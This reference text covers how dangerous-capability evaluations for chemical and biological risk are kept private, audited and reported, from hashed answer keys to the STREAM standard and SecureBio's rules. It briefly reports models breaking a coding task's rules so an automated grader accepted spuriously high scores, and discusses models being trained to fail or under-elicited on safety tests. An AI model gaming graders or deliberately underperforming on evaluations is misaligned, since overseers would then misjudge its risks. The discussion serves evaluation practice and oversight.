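Some questions are harmless but have hazardous answers. Bricman proposes publishing such questions with hashed answers. A hash function turns text into a code from which the text is practically impossible to recover. Anyone could check a model's answer by hashing it and comparing the two codes. To check the answer key, experts would answer one another's questions and hash their answers. The organiser would keep only the questions on which the codes matched, without seeing the answers.

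The method requires short answers with one exact form, such as the standard name of a chemical, because changing a single letter produces a different code. The answers must also be hard to guess. Bricman suggests using a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per attempt on one processor core. At that speed, trying 10,000 chemical names would take about a week. If an AI model could narrow the list to 100, trying them all would take less than two hours, so the method becomes less secure as models improve. It is also unsuitable for troubleshooting questions that need a rubric. For those, evaluators would have to show the answer key to vetted readers instead.

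Other test sets are hazardous because their questions, though harmless individually, together show which topics matter. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) describes WMDP's questions as generally benign, yet Li and colleagues left some areas of biology out of it because they couldn't list them publicly. Removing technical details from each question wouldn't help, because an attacker could still learn where to look from the topics. Evaluators could publish a few examples that don't reveal the overall selection, and let vetted readers see the full set.

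Keeping an answer private may achieve little if attackers can already get it from a current model. They can if the model is free to download, or if a public chatbot answers without refusing, but not if only a developer's internal helpful-only version will answer. Even when the answer is easy to get, the question may still be an attention hazard, because an attacker might not have thought to ask it. Contamination and optimisation are smaller concerns for a saturated question. An evaluator could retire such a question from the test and publish it, unless it draws attention to something dangerous.

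## What outsiders cannot check when the questions are private

Evaluators who keep their questions private lose some external scrutiny, which is the ability of someone without a stake in the result to find an error and say so. That person needs access to the test, expertise and the freedom to publish. A contractor who has read the test under a confidentiality agreement may be able to find an error but not be free to publish it.

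### What reading the questions can reveal

Someone who can read the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules can check whether the key is right, whether any question is ambiguous, and whether the scoring rejects good answers or accepts bad ones. They can also compare the questions with the threat model, and may find that most concern steps an attacker would find easy. A few errors can change a finding. In the imaginary biology test described earlier, the model beat the biologists' median by only six questions out of 120.

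An outsider can't detect weak elicitation from the questions alone. They need to know which prompts and tools the evaluators used, how many attempts they allowed, and preferably what the model did in each one. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argues that developers underestimate their models through poor elicitation and share too little for outsiders to tell how badly. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, for example, Anthropic seems to have substantially under-elicited Claude 3.7 Sonnet on at least one of the tests behind its claim that the model could not do software tasks that take people two to eight hours.

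Outsiders also cannot detect selective reporting by reading the questions. A developer could run ten tests and publish only the seven most reassuring results, and those seven tests may still be flawless. To find the omission, an outsider would need a list of every test the developer ran, including abandoned ones.

### Three audits of difficult tests

Between February and July 2026, OpenAI and Epoch AI reported errors in a large share of the questions in each of three well-known tests. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro give a model a description of a change that programmers made to a real software project. The model writes its own version, and hidden automated checks determine whether the code works. FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours, and sometimes days, to solve.

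| Test | Who audited it | Sample | Questions public? | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because a model often failed them | Yes | At least 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI, July 2026 | The 731 tasks in the public part | Yes | About 30% |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, June 2026 | All 350 problems | Only 12 | 42% |

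OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to weed out bad problems from an older test. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers later reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. For 35.5% of these 138 problems, the checks required details that the description didn't. One set of checks failed any solution that lacked a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. For another 18.8%, the checks covered features that the description had left out.

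The 59.4% figure covers only problems that a model often failed, which are more likely to be flawed than the rest of the test. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall rate would be about 16%. The sample was also unlikely to include many problems whose checks are too lenient, since models tend to pass those.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the LessWrong forum, audited 100 randomly chosen problems. Its most common criticism was that the checks were too lenient. In one task, the model had to let people register without an email address, but both checks supplied an address, so neither tested the requirement. In another, a correct solution would fail because the checks predated a bug fix by the project's programmers.

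OpenAI later agreed that the test was unsound. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those broken, and a separate group of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true share could be higher.

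By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model could score that high only by passing at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient checks would explain some of those passes, and copying may explain others. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

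Epoch AI itself checked FrontierMath. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the problems, and a month later Epoch AI released a new version with 135 corrected and 12 removed (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a short news summary, reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The errors therefore did not badly mislead users who only wanted to know which model was ahead, but they would have misled a developer comparing a score with a fixed threshold, because the scores were too low.

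### What the audits imply for safety tests

None of the three is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and we can't infer from their error rates how many mistakes a virology test contains. Both SWE-bench tests reuse old software projects, whose programmers weren't writing exam questions, whereas specialists usually write biological questions from scratch and review one another's work. But mathematicians also wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, so expert review doesn't guarantee a correct answer key. Getting the key right may be even harder in biology, where specialists can disagree about the answer. Epoch AI observed that the Virology Capabilities Test's questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of expert consensus.

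Some scoring problems in private safety tests are known because developers reported them. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that two versions of an in-house programming task were no longer reliable. It had used them to judge whether models could speed up AI research. Models had to make a piece of code faster without using certain methods. Recent models often broke the rules, and the automated grader accepted the results, which produced "spuriously high scores".

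Anthropic warned that a set of 33 questions about biological weapons had "low scoring reliability" because people marked the answers. Claude Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of those questions, and two older models did so on 18. An outsider who can't see the answers can't tell whether the newer model knew less or the markers were stricter.

Overly strict scoring or a wrong answer key usually makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer on a dangerous-capability test. Comparing the model with human experts offers some protection that a fixed threshold does not, because the same bad questions also lower the experts' scores.

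A few flawed problems can change which side of a threshold a model falls on, as Anthropic's use of SWE-bench Verified shows. The company included the test's hardest problems in its safety evaluations, and treated a pass rate of 50% or less as evidence that a model couldn't reliably do long software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21 of 45, or 47%. If four of the 24 problems it failed were impossible, its score on the rest would be 21 out of 41, or 51%. Contamination could also have inflated the score, and Anthropic drew on other evidence, including a survey of its staff. Anyone can examine these 45 problems for flaws because they are public, but only Anthropic and its partners can do that for its private tests.

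### Anthropic's planning trial of Claude Opus 4

A trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025 shows what outsiders cannot see when a test concerns a weapon. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans using a detailed rubric.

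Anthropic reported an average score of 25% for the internet group and 63% for people using Claude Opus 4, which it calculated as an uplift of 2.53 times. It considered the risk acceptable at an uplift of 2.8 times or less, and considered the risk significantly higher at five times or more.

Epoch AI pointed out that the internet group scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would have required a score of 125%. If plans can score at most 100%, nobody could have reached the upper threshold. The threshold would make sense if scores could go above 100%, but Anthropic published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores. Anthropic might also have chosen the threshold before it knew the internet group's score. A fivefold uplift would have been possible if that group had scored 20% or less.

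Anthropic gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. If raw uplift means the difference between the two scores, reaching 0.8 would have required a score of 105%. Epoch AI suggested that Anthropic might instead have divided the difference by the higher score. A fivefold uplift always equals 0.8 under that formula, so the two thresholds would be the same and equally impossible to reach.

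The lower threshold could be reached with a score of 70%. Opus 4 scored below that, but Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards anyway, so the confusion did not lead to a lax decision. But the result depended on how Deloitte marked a handful of plans. If the internet group had ten members and one of them had scored 25 points less, the group's average would have been 22.5% and the uplift 2.8 times.

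Seeing the rubric would also help outsiders understand what 63% means. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so the rubric evidently gives substantial credit to plans that might not work. It might reward thorough writing, which chatbots are good at, more than getting past the hardest steps. Deloitte also updated the rubric, and outsiders can't see what changed.

Developers have a good reason to withhold the rubric, because an attacker could learn from it what a sound plan contains, but the highest possible score would be no use to one. Epoch AI concluded that information hazards were "unlikely to be the full story" behind such omissions. Developers also left out how they had elicited their models' abilities and who had done the red-teaming. OpenAI, for example, did not say whether the people who probed o3 and o4-mini for biological risks were experts. Epoch AI found that it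 could do little more than take the companies' word for their private tests, although the companies have an incentive to test too little or to play down what they find.

Anthropic, which attracted this criticism, had disclosed more than its competitors. Of the seven developers in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported a human uplift trial. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not given clear thresholds for any of their individual biological tests, and four other developers had not said whether they ran any. Epoch AI could spot the problem with the 125% figure only because Anthropic had published both a threshold and a baseline.

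Anthropic does not appear to have replied directly. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) describes the trial again but still gives neither the rubric nor the range of scores.

Anthropic reported a different trial more clearly that November. Experts with doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol for a virus. The thresholds, which Anthropic set in advance, were a score more than double the internet group's or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic also disclosed that participants had four days, up from two in an earlier version.

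Experts with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as much as the internet group and averaged 5.8 critical failures. Readers can work out from these figures that the internet group's score, about 34%, was low enough to be doubled, and that the group with Claude missed the threshold by only about one percentage point. With a gap that small, the marking matters, but Anthropic did not publish this rubric either.

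Anthropic says it shares its complete assessment of these weapons risks, including results too sensitive to publish, with its external red-teamers and the partners who test its models before release. This counts as outside scrutiny only if these people have no stake in the result and are allowed to publish the errors they find.

### Who could see FrontierMath

A company with a direct interest in a test's scores may be able to read questions that are kept from the public. When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, the public understood that the problems were secret. OpenAI had paid for the work, but Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and got it shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model.

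Epoch AI then updated its paper to mention OpenAI's support, but didn't explain what OpenAI could see until it published *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Many of the mathematicians who had contributed problems knew nothing about this arrangement.

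Critics worried that OpenAI might train on the FrontierMath problems, or use the scores to choose between versions of a model, which would tune the model to the test without training on the problems. An Epoch AI employee said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. *bruce's Shortform*, a summary of the dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays an OpenAI employee's statement that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Nobody has shown otherwise, but outsiders had no way to check. The holdout set, which might have revealed an inflated score, was still unfinished.

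This arrangement was almost the reverse of what external scrutiny requires. OpenAI had a stake in the scores and could read nearly everything, but Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to independent mathematicians, who had no such stake.

Google's access was different. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that when Epoch AI tested a Google system on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the system's developers never saw the problems. The system solved 23 of 48. Under these conditions, Google's developers could not have noticed a faulty problem. Epoch AI soon corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in that tier, so some of the system's 25 failures may have been correct answers.

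Readers learn little from the label "private" unless the evaluator also states who has seen the questions, who has seen the answers, and who can grant or refuse access. For a dangerous-capability test, the most important fact is whether the developer has seen the questions or answers, because a developer that has seen them could train its model to fail.

### Flaws in public tests

Publishing a test doesn't ensure that anyone will correct it. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI released its audit. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, other people had already documented some of the flaws, but developers kept reporting scores. One commenter on that post had audited all of SWE-bench Pro, concluded that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, and reported this to the test's maintainers, who did not reply. The test has also entered debates about safety. The Center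 for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the organisation would track models' scores on it, partly to "ground AI safety discussions".

FrontierMath's errors lasted about 19 months, from its announcement to the corrected version, close to the 18 months for SWE-bench Verified. Two tests are too few to show whether public or private tests get corrected sooner, but there is no sign here that publishing the questions makes much difference by itself.

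Specialists may also find more mistakes than the public would. Few people could spot a mistake in a problem that takes a mathematician days to solve, and OpenAI's audits depended on paying several engineers to study each task. OpenAI also says that AI models have made flaws much easier to detect. The owner of a private test can use both engineers and models without publishing anything, as Epoch AI did when it corrected FrontierMath.

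However, the owner of a private test decides whether to look for errors and whether to announce them. The LessWrong audit of SWE-bench Pro needed nobody's permission, and it appeared months before OpenAI changed its mind. Readers could look up the disputed tasks and judge them. Outsiders could not have published a similar audit of FrontierMath, and they cannot check Epoch AI's corrections now, because 326 of the remaining 338 problems are still private.

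For hazardous questions, readers' expertise and independence probably matter more than their number. A few virologists with no ties to the developer or the test's maker could reveal most of what a public release would, if they could publish how many errors they found and how much those errors changed the score.

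## Reporting methods without releasing the questions

A developer can keep every question private and still publish a detailed account of how it built, ran and marked a test. Readers of a good account can judge whether the test fits the threat model, whether the comparison with people was fair, how hard the developer tried to draw out the model's ability, and how much of the score could be due to chance. They can't tell whether a particular answer in the key is correct.

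### What STREAM requires

STREAM, a reporting standard from August 2025, lists what such an account should contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues wrote it with feedback from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). The first version covers chemistry and biology benchmarks and isn't meant to be sufficient for uplift studies or red-teaming.

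The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a whole point. Only information in the model report counts, so a developer gets no credit for details that appear only in a benchmark's original paper.

Under the three criteria on threat relevance, the developer must describe the attacker, the type of weapon and the ability of concern, explain whether the test could rule that ability in or out, and include at least one question with an answer. For full credit, the developer must also give the scores that would rule the ability in or out and state whether it chose them before running the test. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a developer decides in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert troubleshooting ability.

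Nine criteria cover how the test was made and marked. The report must give the number of questions, their format, who wrote the answer key and how it was checked. If people marked the answers, the report should give their qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how well they agreed. If a model did the marking, the report must name the model and state whether anyone compared its marks with those of people or another model. Automated marking can differ considerably from human marking. In joint tests reported by AISI, two models that judged the safety of AI agents' actions disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages they were more lenient than the reviewers.

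For elicitation, the developer must report which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, and which prompts and tools it used. Full credit requires details such as computing limits and any data used for further training. Without this information, readers may mistake a refusal for inability. SecureBio corrected the scores for refusals when it compared a pre-release model with others on two of its biology tests, because two of the other models had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions.

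The performance criteria call for average or best scores, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions, such as with extra tools. The best score can matter more than the average because one dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm.

If the developer compares the model with people, it must report the number of participants, their qualifications and their scores, as well as how it recruited them, how long they had and what motivated them. If it doesn't compare the model with people, it must explain why and offer some other comparison. Experts who made little effort would set a low baseline, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

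The last five criteria concern the developer's conclusions, and little of the information they require would help an attacker. The developer must state which results would have changed its conclusion and whether it recorded them in advance. It must also predict how much the model might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it, describe any serious disagreement among its staff, and state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release.

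The standard is strict. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion that applies.

### Omitting a detail and attesting to it

If a detail is too hazardous to publish, the developer can leave it out without losing credit, provided it shows the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, states in the report that it has done so, and prints that party's attestation about the withheld material. For example, a developer could withhold the methods it used to get around a model's safeguards, because they might also work for attackers.

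An attestation adds very little if it confirms only that an institute received the material. Readers would learn much more from how many questions the institute read, what it checked and which errors it found. STREAM's general rule requires only that the attestation be relevant to the withheld detail. The terms on which evaluators work also matter. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a company keep editorial control and allow only narrowly defined redactions.

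### Three tiers of disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has a more cautious scheme for biological tests, based on preliminary thinking among its member companies. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information by who should receive it. The public gets the research question, the general method, the main findings, the study's limitations and one example question, redacted if necessary. Trusted networks, which include government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, also get fully specified threat models and detailed methods. Private datasets go only to developers, evaluators and national security bodies that need them for a decision.

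Some of these placements depend on the results. If a test reveals a weakness that attackers could exploit, the developer may withhold even the name of the model. It could share the details more widely once it has fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months.

The Forum would share information more widely only when there is high confidence that this is safe. By contrast, the default in the Canadian government's post for the AAIMES Network is openness. When the questions are hazardous, evaluators should describe how they built and validated the set, and publish metadata such as the questions' subjects, languages and dates. They might also publish synthetic examples, which resemble the real questions but aren't part of the test.

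| Information | STREAM | Frontier Model Forum | Canadian advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Public, at least in outline | Full version for trusted networks | Public statement of the risk and context tested |
| Detailed methods | Public, with attestations for hazardous parts | Trusted networks, unless the benchmark is public | Public, except for anything that would help attackers |
| Questions | At least one public example, redacted if necessary | One redacted public example; private datasets only for those who need them | Metadata and possibly synthetic examples; hazardous sets only for vetted recipients |

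A synthetic example avoids leaking a real question, but readers have to trust the evaluator that it resembles the test. A redacted question lets them see part of the test itself.

STREAM and the Forum conflict over threat models, though less than the table suggests. A developer could meet STREAM's minimum with much less than a fully specified threat model, by writing that it is worried about novices using a known virus and is testing whether the model gives expert laboratory advice. Full credit is harder to reconcile with the Forum's tiers because the developer must also explain why the ability would help an attacker, which can mean identifying a bottleneck. In STREAM's example, the developer writes that specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for novices. Scientists already discuss that barrier openly, so publishing the sentence would probably do no harm. Publishing a ranked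 list of the techniques that novices fail at would be riskier, and the developer could keep that list private.

STREAM and the Forum disagree more seriously over elicitation. STREAM gives full credit only for a detailed public account of the methods used, including sample prompts where possible. The Forum reserves even a general description of these methods for trusted networks, although it acknowledges that many experts wanted that description to be public. It suggests that developers could at least publish how many hours they spent on elicitation, but readers couldn't tell from that number alone whether the elicitation was any good.

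Attestation could reconcile the two schemes, because a member of the trusted network could read the elicitation details and publish a judgment of them. The Forum's tiers don't require this, so the public would not learn whether the elicitation was good just from knowing that experts had seen the details, even if those experts thought it was poor.

Outside parties also need records to inspect. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, how an automated marker judged those outputs, and which settings they tried and discarded. The guide also recommends preregistration, which means approving the experiments and a draft of the report before starting work on the model. It covers how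 to run existing automated tests, but not how to build new ones or interpret the results, so it complements STREAM.

The paper recommends, as a starting point, that evaluators use 70% to 80% of a test's questions to tune their prompts and settings, and only the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. This makes the number of questions especially important to report, because a 120-question test would leave only 24 to 36 for the final score. A score of 50% on 30 questions has a standard error of about 9 points, twice as large as on all 120.

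### How three model reports compared with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compares OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. All three reports predate STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time.

Each report covered less than 60% of the applicable criteria for every test whose scores appear in the study's text. Anthropic at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria for its best-reported test, and Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for questions on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for longer questions on biological risks.

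The developers could have improved their reports considerably by copying one another. Reed and colleagues counted 23 criteria, presumably because several of the 28 are alternatives. Sixteen of the 23 were met at least partly by one developer or another, and eight were met fully. For example, all three developers used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals and no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores and no labelled confidence intervals.

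All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Secrecy might explain the missing elicitation details, but it's a weaker excuse for the missing example questions, since OpenAI had published a redacted question in 2024.

Missing details can change how a result looks. For example, a change of test format can hide an improvement between models. According to OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests that the newer model was no better. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single answer. SecureBio tested both models on a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio recommended the harder version only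 after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could not have warned readers that it had departed from that advice.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did. But it gives readers a far better idea of the model's ability than knowing only that it outscored earlier Gemini models.

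The grading has limits. All three graders had helped write STREAM, though they sent their judgments to the companies for comment before finishing. They had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time. Nobody appears to have graded any 2026 reports against STREAM, so these scores don't show how well developers report their tests now.

Other reviews found that reports omit information that has nothing to do with hazardous questions and would not help an attacker, such as who paid for a test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators publish the context of a test, including who ran it, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the work. The paper scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.25 for describing what the evaluation covered and 1.15 for its procedures,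 but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

Some developers said almost nothing about their methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) notes that Meta reported expert-designed tests for weapons risks without giving any details or numerical results. *EvalCards* (2025) cites Google's release post for Gemini Flash 2.0, which mentioned a review by an internal safety committee but not the committee's findings or the benchmarks it used.

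Private tests don't have to be this obscure. In November, the Future of Life Institute listed one company's 23 private hacking challenges, which cover five kinds of vulnerability, and its simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. The company had also described its scoring and the tools the model could use. Readers could tell roughly what kind of hacking the tests covered without seeing any solutions.

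### Releasing part of a test

Evaluators can also publish some of the test itself, at minimum one redacted question. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented question about modifying a pathogen. They remove the pathogen's name, the trait and nearly all of the answer, but readers can still see that the question calls for a full laboratory protocol, that a good answer runs to more than 1,000 words, and that the difficulty is about average for the test. Readers can't check the answer, and they have to trust the developer's word that the question is typical.

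A random sample of questions would reveal more, especially with transcripts showing everything the model wrote and did. If 10% of the questions in a large test were flawed, a random sample of ten would include at least one flawed question about 65% of the time, and a sample of 30 about 96% of the time. An outside party could pick the question numbers so that the evaluator can't choose its best questions. Sampling works only if readers can recognise a flaw and most of the questions are safe to publish. If the evaluator removed the hazardous questions first, the sample would represent only the harmless part of the test.

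The evaluator can instead divide the test permanently into a public part and a private part, as METR does with its tasks. Outsiders can then run the public tasks, examine the scoring and see whether they get similar results. They learn less about the private tasks, which may differ in difficulty or quality. Publishing too many tasks also brings back the problem of training towards the test. The AAIMES Network concludes that evaluators can substantially reduce contamination only by withholding a large proportion of the questions.

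### One test, reported twice

The imaginary biology test from the beginning of this reference had 120 troubleshooting questions, all of them private. The developer reported it in one line:

> The model scored 60% on a biology troubleshooting test, above an expert baseline of 55%. We have applied our stronger safeguards.

With a few more invented details, the same developer could have written this:

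> We are concerned about a small group with one trained biologist and a modest laboratory. We think failed experiments would hold such a group back, so we tested whether the model can explain why an experiment failed. The questions are about a harmless organism that requires similar techniques to a dangerous one, but we have not shown that skill with one carries over to the other. Four biologists wrote 129 questions, each worth one point. Two others checked the answers, and we dropped nine questions on which they disagreed. A separate group of 20 biologists with doctorates, recruited from two universities, then took the test. They had eight hours each and could use the internet but not AI. We paid them by the hour, with bonuses for high scores. Their median score was 66 out of 120. We tested the release version of the model, but without its training to refuse, and gave it a search tool. Two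 engineers spent two weeks improving the prompts on separate practice questions. In a single run, the model scored 72 out of 120, or 60% (95% confidence interval 51% to 69%). Another model marked its answers. Specialists re-marked a random 30 and found two that should have been marked wrong. Specialists marked all the biologists' answers. Before the test, we told an outside institute that a score above 66 would trigger stronger safeguards. The institute has since read our full threat model and all 120 questions. It disputes the answers to three questions but states that dropping them would not change the result.

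The longer version reveals no question, answer or ranked list of obstacles, but it answers most of what a careful reader would ask.

| Reader's question | What the longer version shows |
|---|---|
| Whom is the developer worried about? | A small group with one trained biologist |
| Is the harmless organism a good substitute? | The techniques are similar, but nobody has tested the link |
| Did the biologists have a fair chance? | They had time, internet access and a reason to try |
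| Could the model's lead be due to chance? | Yes, because 55% is within the confidence interval |
| Is the marking reliable? | The automated marker was too generous on two of 30 answers |
| Did the developer choose the threshold afterwards? | No, an outside institute knew it beforehand |
| Is the answer key sound? | The institute disputes three answers out of 120 |

The extra detail also makes the result look less certain. If the automated marker was equally lenient throughout, it wrongly accepted about eight of the 120 answers, and the model's true score was about 64, below the threshold of 66. Applying the safeguards was still a reasonable precaution, but someone who read only the one-line version would have had no reason to doubt that the model had outperformed most of the biologists.

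A reader can't tell from either version whether this group would get stuck on failed experiments, whether two weeks of work on the prompts was enough, or whether the developer ran other tests and didn't report them.

### A complete report of a bad test

STREAM grades how a test is reported, not the test itself. A developer could earn full marks for its report on an easy biology exam with a faulty answer key if the report described the exam completely and admitted its limitations. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe.

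Completeness scores may even mislead people. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a common format for reporting results and a tool that applies it to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. The format also doesn't cover whether a model's score is good enough to count as safe.

Full reporting still makes bad tests easier to recognise, as it did with the thresholds in Anthropic's planning trial of Claude Opus 4. Readers who know that a test consists of 30 multiple-choice questions from textbooks have reason to doubt that it measures laboratory skill, even if they can't see the questions.

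These methods all depend on the developer's honesty. A developer could misstate how long it spent on elicitation or leave out an embarrassing result, and the report would look just as complete. Omissions are especially hard to detect under STREAM because some of its requirements apply only where relevant. For instance, a developer must disclose signs that the experts were poorly motivated, but if it says nothing, readers can't tell whether there were none. Recording the threshold with an outsider in advance prevents the developer from secretly changing it later, but readers have to trust the developer on most other claims unless someone independent has seen the logs.

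### Why a claim of inability needs more disclosure

Some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability than when they report that it has one. The Frontier Model Forum's reasons are that there is less to hide if the model can't do something dangerous, and that outsiders need the details to check a claim about safety.

The first reason is only partly convincing. One model's failure doesn't make the questions harmless, since an attacker could put them to a better model or use them as a list of topics to study. The reason applies better to transcripts and prompts, because a record of useless answers gives an attacker little help.

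The need for outside review is a stronger reason to report methods. A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the threat model, the proxy and the elicitation were all sound, and readers can't assess any of these from a score. Developers also have more to gain from finding that a model lacks a harmful capability. If that finding is wrong, much of the harm falls on the public, whereas a false alarm mainly hurts the developer and its customers.

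A developer that claims its model lacks a dangerous capability should publish its elicitation methods and budgets in detail, along with sample transcripts of the model's failures, and get an attestation for whatever it must leave out. For a model that has crossed a threshold, the Forum would allow researchers to publish little more than the overall level of risk. That keeps hazardous details private, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the new safeguards are strong enough for what the model can do.

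## Outside evaluators that keep their own tests private

When a developer reports results on its own test, readers have to trust what it says about the questions it chose and the answers it marked. A third-party evaluator can do both jobs instead by running its own private test on a model before the developer releases it. SecureBio does this with the Virology Capabilities Test and several similar sets. NIST, a US government agency, has also started a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

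When an outside evaluator keeps its test private, the developer can't pick easy questions or decide how strictly to mark the answers. The developer would also struggle to train a model to fail a test that the developer has never seen. The evaluator can put the same questions to several companies' models, so readers can compare the scores.

The public still can't see the questions or the answer key, though, and now has to trust the evaluator that wrote them. Evaluators can make the same mistakes as developers, and those mistakes may spread further, because a wrong answer key distorts the scores of every company that relies on the test. The developer also still decides which version of the model the evaluator can test and for how long.

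### SecureBio's rules

SecureBio has published the rules it follows whenever it assesses a model. Six of them deal with the secrecy of its tests or the developer's influence over the results.

| Rule | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a holdout set that no outside organisation receives | Hiding a leak of the other questions | Running the holdout questions on a developer's servers may expose them |
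| Add canary strings and look for leaked tasks | Training on a leaked copy by accident | Deliberate training, and copies without the string |
| Give firms no answers or scoring information for private tests | Training a model on the official answers | A firm that has the questions could work out its own answers |
| Report only overall scores | Finding out which questions the model got wrong | Training the model on the whole subject |
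| Forbid firms to train on any part of the tests | Deliberate training, if the firm keeps its word | Outsiders can't inspect the training data |
| Give developers no power to redact results to hide performance or unfavourable findings | Selective reporting | Developers can still ask for the removal of confidential business information |

These rules protect better against inflated scores than against falsely low ones. A developer would need the right answers, or experts who could work them out, to train a model to answer the questions correctly, but could train it to fail with the questions alone, because any wrong answer or refusal would do. Withholding the answer key therefore protects a dangerous-capability test less than it protects an ordinary exam. The holdout set would help expose a model that had learned to fail specific questions, but not one that had learned to do badly at virology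 in general.

The ban on training depends on a contract. SecureBio says its procedures would withstand harmful misuse even if a firm broke the terms, but doesn't explain how in the rules. SecureBio also reserves the right to change or decline an evaluation if the protections are inadequate.

Developers read SecureBio's reports before publication and can point out confidential business information for removal. If a developer calls an embarrassing detail confidential, the rules don't specify who decides whether it is. SecureBio also withholds hazardous material on its own initiative. To decide what is hazardous, it checks whether the material falls within the part of BioTIER that models should refuse to answer, or consults people from universities, civil society and governments. It then states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

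There is some evidence that evaluators do publish unfavourable findings. After OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of organisations in June 2026, SecureBio tested its safeguards with BioTIER. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best-performing models refuse more than 90%. SecureBio also disclosed that OpenAI had cut short its time with Astra.

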